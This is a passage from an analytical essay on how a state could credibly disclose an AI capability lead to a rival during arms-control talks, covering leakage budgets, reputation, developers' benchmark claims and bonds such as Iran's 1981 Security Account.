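The first bound limits what B can learn about one record, and the second limits how far a reported score can drift from a model's real ability. Neither measures months of lead. The single bit that saved B two months in the invented case would look tiny in such a calculation. A can use the bounds to design safer releases, but it still has to estimate what each release is worth to B.

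### A leakage budget

A could keep an account of its losses, much as a company keeps track of spending on a project:

1. Before the talks, set the most lead that A is willing to lose in total.
2. Estimate the cost of each disclosure, including what it adds to earlier ones.
3. Charge everything B learns to the same account, including public releases, gossip and thefts.
4. Before each round, compare what A expects to gain from it with what it expects to lose.
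5. Stop when the next concession is worth less than the next loss, or when the account is empty.

A needs to cap the total lead it loses as well as weigh each round separately. Suppose the training limit is worth four months of lead to A, each round loses A one month of lead, and A always sees a 30% chance that the next round will persuade B. Each round looks worthwhile, because 30% of four months is 1.2 months. But there is a 12% chance that six rounds in a row will fail, and A would then have lost six months of lead seeking a training limit worth four. B could also exploit the round-by-round comparison by always seeming to need one more demonstration. A could prevent this by fixing the cap beforehand and keeping it secret.

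For the second step, A could give the planned disclosure to a group of its own researchers who don't know how the model works, and measure how much faster they progress than a similar group without it. The estimate would be rough, since B's laboratories may have knowledge that the test group lacks. A should use the higher estimate when unsure, because it can recover from an overcautious round more easily than from a leak.

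The third step includes disclosures that A never meant for B. A company in A may publish a paper, or a customer may describe what the model can do. A should also assume that anything a third country learns will reach B. *Reselling Information* (2020) finds that when buyers can resell information, its price falls to zero once two parties hold it, because each can undercut the other. If A shows its evidence to State C, B may be able to get it from C in exchange for much less than the concession A wants.

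#### The budget for State A

A values the limit at four months of lead and thinks the talks have a 75% chance of success, so it will accept at most three months of leakage in total. The table shows how A might use up those three months, again with invented figures.

| Event | Months lost | Total so far | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A announces that the model exists | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| A's model takes a sealed test, and B sees only the score | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
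| B's experts ask 60 questions at a supervised terminal | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| A researcher from A mentions a training detail at a conference | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

A gets nothing in return for the announcement, which is the first stage. In return for the test, it asks B for the list of data centres, and in return for the session with B's experts, it asks for a one-month pause in new training runs. The remark at the conference gets A nothing and uses up a fifth of the leakage budget.

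A had planned to show B samples of the model's research next, but that would lose A another month, and it has only 0.6 months left in its budget. A second session with B's experts, on new problems, would lose it 0.3 months. If A thinks the session would raise the chance of an agreement by 10 percentage points, the session is worth 0.4 months, so A should hold it. If a third session would add only five points, it would be worth 0.2 months but lose A another 0.3. A should then stop after the second session, having lost 2.7 months in total, even though 0.3 months of its budget remain.

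### How new progress refills the lead

The account so far leaves out A's own research. During the talks, B works towards matching A's present model while A's laboratories build a better one. Let *g* be the number of months B would need to match one month of A's progress. Without disclosure, A's lead changes by *g* − 1 months each month, so it stays the same if *g* is 1 and grows by 0.3 months every month if *g* is 1.3.

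At that rate, A could hold one supervised session a month indefinitely without shrinking its lead. If the talks in the example lasted five months, A's lead would fall by 2.7 months through disclosure and grow by 1.5 through research, leaving 7.8 months. New results would also give A more to show, so B would have a reason to keep talking after seeing everything A first planned to reveal.

A should add new progress to the budget only after measuring it, because research leaders who want the talks to continue could otherwise promise whatever progress the next disclosure required. Some leaks also carry over to the new model. If the detail from the conference makes all of B's research 10% faster, B catches up by an extra 0.1 months every month. Over a year, A would lose 1.2 months of its lead, twice the 0.6 it had entered in the account.

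If the talks succeeded, A would largely stop rebuilding its lead, because the limit would slow A's training as well as B's. Any leakage from inspections would then reduce a lead that A could no longer restore. If A began with a lead of 7.8 months and each inspection reduced what remained by 5%, monthly visits would leave it with 2.8 months after twenty months. Six visits over the same period would leave 5.7 months, but B would have to trust A for more than three months between visits.

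## Reputation and bonds where no court can enforce

State A's leakage budget is based on the assumption that State B believes only what it can check, so A gives up part of its lead each time it wants to raise B's confidence. If A's past claims had proved accurate, B might accept less evidence for the next one. A could also pledge something valuable that it would risk losing if it made a false claim.

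### Judging a claim by the seller's record

The simplest form of reputation is the past value of similar information, which Arrow thought a poor guide for buyers. If information is worth more to some buyers than to others, those who rely on its average past value will buy the wrong information, and some information won't reach the buyers who value it most.

B would have similar trouble with an average. If the true lead had usually been half what A's laboratories claimed in the past, B would read "nine months" as four and a half. It would underrate A if the claim was accurate and overrate A if the real lead was two months. A would also have a reason to claim 18 months next time.

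Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, argued that buyers can often judge the individual seller instead. A seller can usually say what a piece of information is about without giving it away. If that were impossible, nobody could ask a question without already knowing the answer. In Leppälä's model, undisclosed information is worth the product of three things:

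- relevance, the value to the buyer of knowing the fact
- capability, the probability that the seller really knows it
- reliability, the probability that the seller will pass it on honestly once the buyer has paid.

Suppose a fact is worth $100 to a buyer. A seller with a capability of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.9 offers an expected value of $72, while a competitor with 0.6 and 0.5 offers $30. Passing on information costs almost nothing, so the competitor will cut its price towards zero, and the better seller can charge the $42 difference, even though nobody owns the information and customers are free to resell it. If the customers are rival firms, they can't resell it convincingly. A firm that told a rival the truth would lose part of its own advantage, so the rival expects a lie.

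A can easily give B some evidence of its capability, in Leppälä's sense. He treats visible spending on research as a sign that the seller knows something, and B can count A's data centres from satellite photographs. Reliability is harder to show. The original seller in the model gains nothing by lying, and Leppälä assumes that someone with nothing to gain from a lie will be honest. Without that assumption there is no trade. A does gain if B overestimates its lead, so it is like the model's reselling firm, which nobody believes. Leppälä left reputation in repeated sales to later research, but A would have to depend on it.

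### When honesty and restraint pay

A needs a reputation for telling the truth, and B needs one for not exploiting what A shows it. Either reputation can hold if the two states expect to keep dealing with each other and a breach would end those dealings.

Let *g* be what a state gains once by breaking trust, and *v* what it gains in each later period if the dealing continues. The discount factor δ (delta) is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today. It is lower for an impatient state and for one that expects the talks to collapse. Continued dealing is worth δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* and so on, which adds up to δ*v*/(1 − δ). Breaking trust therefore doesn't pay as long as

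*g* ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × *v*.

If *v* is 10, good behaviour can be sustained against a temptation of up to 90 when δ is 0.9, but only up to 10 when δ is 0.5.

For A, *g* is the concession it could win by exaggerating, and *v* is the benefit of B believing its later claims. For B, *g* is the research time it could save by misusing the evidence, and *v* is what it gains from further evidence and from A's continued restraint.

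The formula assumes that the other side notices a breach at once, but B might need nine months to discover that A had lied. If each period is a month and A loses B's trust only in the ninth, the threat of losing it deters only lies that gain A up to about 39, instead of 90. Sealed records that A opens on a fixed schedule would shorten the delay. Copying by B is harder to discover because it happens inside B's laboratories. If A had a 20% chance of ever detecting it, the same future dealings would deter only copying that gains B up to 18. A therefore has less reason to rely on B's restraint than B has to rely on A's honesty, unless their agreement covers only breaches that A can observe itself.

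### Why reputation weakens when the stakes are highest

A capability that both sides consider decisive raises *g* and lowers δ. Suppose the evidence in an ordinary exchange is worth 60 to B, which is safely below 90. If B comes to think that A's research could decide which country dominates the other, the same evidence might be worth 500. B would also expect one side to soon become too strong to need anyone's trust. If that lowers δ to 0.5, future dealing protects evidence worth only up to 10.

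A faces the same temptation. A bluff that stopped B's training for a year might let A win outright, and A would then care little whether B trusted it. Sobel, an economist who modelled trust between parties unsure of each other's motives, found that people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. He also found that they can sometimes gain by using that credibility to deceive. B should therefore be as wary of A's good record on small matters as A is of B's.

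Political scientists disagree about how much a state's past conduct affects its credibility, but governments act as if it matters. Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged that fear for the Soviet Union's reputation had been one of the main objections to leaving Afghanistan, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The same article describes a study of American crises since the Second World War by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, who concluded that the success of American threats had not depended on whether the United States had carried out earlier ones. But her result concerns threats, and whether a government carries out a threat depends on its interests at the time. A record of factual accuracy may be a better guide to later claims, especially if the same laboratories and officials make them.

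### How accurate developers' claims have been

B can start building such a record from what A's companies say about their public models. On simple, well-known tests, developers have mostly reported accurate figures. Epoch AI compared the scores that eight developers had published or endorsed on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own measurements. The largest difference was 2.8 percentage points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek had reported 71.5% for R1, and Epoch AI measured 71.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant, although Epoch AI's margin of error could have hidden a small exaggeration. Anyone can repeat this test, so a developer that invented a score would probably soon be caught.

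In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could answer 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that Epoch AI published its own results the following April. According to Dataconomy, Epoch AI found a score of around 10%. OpenAI had said that the higher score required a very large amount of computing, and its published results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. The model it released was also a different version. The original claim may well have been true of a system that customers could not use.

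Epoch AI, the tester, had its own conflict of interest but still published the lower score. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had commissioned the test's 300 core problems and that Epoch AI had not explained the relationship clearly enough.

Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score held up, but someone who had judged Meta by that score would have trusted it too much on two other points. In April 2025 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a website that ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to those people, and that the standard model later ranked 32nd. Meta had called its entry experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the customisation clearer. Meta also advertised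 a smaller model, Scout, as able to handle texts of 10 million tokens. In an outside test of comprehension at 120,000 tokens, Scout scored 15.6%, against 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Choosing favourable tests can mislead as much as choosing a favourable version. DeepSeek's figures suggested that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the gap at about eight months. It had reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA, so the two sides differed mainly over which tests to count. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, V4 Pro scored 44% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which protects against one kind of bias. But CAISI works for a rival government, and DeepSeek can't examine a private test. A Chinese official could therefore doubt CAISI's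 eight-month estimate for the same reasons that B doubts A's estimate of nine months.

Outside tests have also supported Anthropic's claim, made in April 2026, that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that it completed 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, considered these results independent support for Anthropic. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. The institute is part of the British government, and a rival of the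 United States might not regard an American ally as independent.

A rival can run such tests itself once a model is public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot released the model. On the same simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. B's own institute could test everything A's companies sell and compare the results with the companies' announcements, and A would reveal nothing beyond what was already on sale.

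In these cases, developers rarely published false numbers. They more often misled people by choosing the version, the amount of computing or the test that suited them. B could therefore put some trust in a figure from A, but much less in A's choice of what to measure. A's reputation would help it more if it named the exact model, the computing used and any tests it had left out. Even so, B would be judging a government with a secret product by the record of companies with public ones, and B couldn't easily reproduce the government's results.

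### What a bond has to do

If reputation is too weak, A could add a bond, as the seller does in Anton and Yao's model. Economists also call such bonds hostages, and Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) examines how they support exchange between firms.

Suppose A could gain 60 by lying, and future dealings with B are worth only 10, so the bond has to cover the other 50. If there is only a 50% chance that someone will expose the lie and seize the bond, it has to be worth 100. If the judge would also wrongly reject 10% of honest claims, the bond has to rise to 125, and an honest A would lose 12.5 on average. An inaccurate judge therefore makes bonds expensive for honest states too.

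The bond must also matter to the state that posts it, and its holder must be willing to enforce the forfeit. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes an English baron, John Marshal, who gave King Stephen his son William as a guarantee that he would surrender a castle. John instead used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons, but Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat.

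### Iran's billion-dollar deposit

The closest precedent for a bond between hostile states comes from the 1981 agreement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. A tribunal in The Hague was to decide claims between the two countries, and Iran guaranteed payment of awards against it. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), the United States transferred about $2 billion of frozen Iranian assets to a Dutch bank, which put $1 billion into a Security Account and sent the rest to Iran. Algeria's central bank acted as escrow agent. Dutch treaty text on Overheid.nl restricts the account to securing and paying the tribunal's awards and gives the Dutch banks immunity from jurisdiction while they carry out these tasks.

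The money in the account worked as intended. In 2003 Iran told the tribunal that no private American claims remained unpaid, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004).

Iran's promise to add more money proved less reliable. Iran had agreed to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million, and it did so for years. In November 1992 large awards reduced the balance to about $254 million, and Iran stopped restoring it to the minimum. Iran argued that enough remained for the outstanding claims, that no state had ever had to give such a guarantee in international litigation, and that the United States had given none in return.

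The United States complained in September 1993, and the tribunal ruled in December 2000 that Iran had broken its obligation. The tribunal issued no order because it expected Iran to comply. Iran did not, and in 2004 the tribunal formally requested compliance while noting that it was "not empowered" to enforce its decisions. It also refused an American request to suspend Iran's own claims until Iran paid.

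B should therefore insist that A deposit the whole bond at the start, because A could break a promise to add to it later. B would also need a much faster judge, because the first ruling took more than seven years and A's lead is nine months. The tribunal's 2004 decision describes an earlier ruling that came too late to help. After two French agents helped sink the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand, France agreed to confine them to a Pacific island for three years, but it let them return to Paris early. By the time arbitrators ruled against France in 1990, the three years had passed, so they could not order France to send the agents back. New Zealand had already handed both agents over from its prisons to French custody, so it had nothing left to withhold.

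Iran also had a reason to post a bond, which A would not have. The United States already held Iran's money, and Iran got much of it back by agreeing to leave some on deposit.

### What A could post

The table compares four possible bonds.

| Bond | Who decides that the claim was false | Who seizes the bond | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets held in B | B's government | B's government | Frozen Iranian and Russian assets |
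| Money in a neutral bank | Judges both sides accept | The bank, on the judges' instructions | Iran's Security Account |
| Chips in joint custody | Judges both sides accept | The custodian, by destroying them | None for chips; Iran's stored centrifuges come closest |
| Prestige | Foreign governments, experts and A's public | Nobody needs to | Soviet missile claims, 1957–61 |

A's assets in B are the easiest for B to seize, but B would be judging a case in which it gains by ruling against A. When Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, they showed that a state holding a rival's money can act without a court. Russia had not pledged those reserves as a guarantee, and other governments now have more reason to keep their money out of a rival's reach. A could hold some of B's assets as security against an unfair seizure,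 but if A caught B copying, B could then threaten to seize A's assets in return.

If a neutral bank holds the bond, B does not directly control the money. The inspectors whom both sides had already accepted as mediators could also serve as judges, so that A would not have to show its secrets to another group. The main difficulty is the size of the bond, because a state that sees AI as vital to its security might consider $1 billion a reasonable price for a successful bluff.

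A could post chips as a bond, stored in a third country under guards from both sides. The chips might be worth more to A than their price, particularly if A couldn't quickly replace them. The custodian should destroy forfeited chips, because giving them to B would give it more reason to dispute an honest claim. Even an honest A would lose something by posting this bond, since locked-up chips do no research and soon become outdated.

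Location matters too. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran stored surplus centrifuges on its own territory, where international inspectors monitored them. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began to bring stored machines back into use. The inspectors could report this but not stop it.

A's leader could stake prestige on a precise public claim without needing a third party to hold the stake, but the risk of embarrassment does not always deter false claims. Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength for about four years from 1957, when few outsiders could check, presumably because he thought exposure unlikely. American satellites then showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, and in October 1961 a senior American official publicly declared that the United States was ahead. A's claim would be even harder for outsiders to check.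 A could make exposure more likely by announcing, along with the claim, the date on which it would open its sealed records to B, so that any refusal to open them would be obvious.
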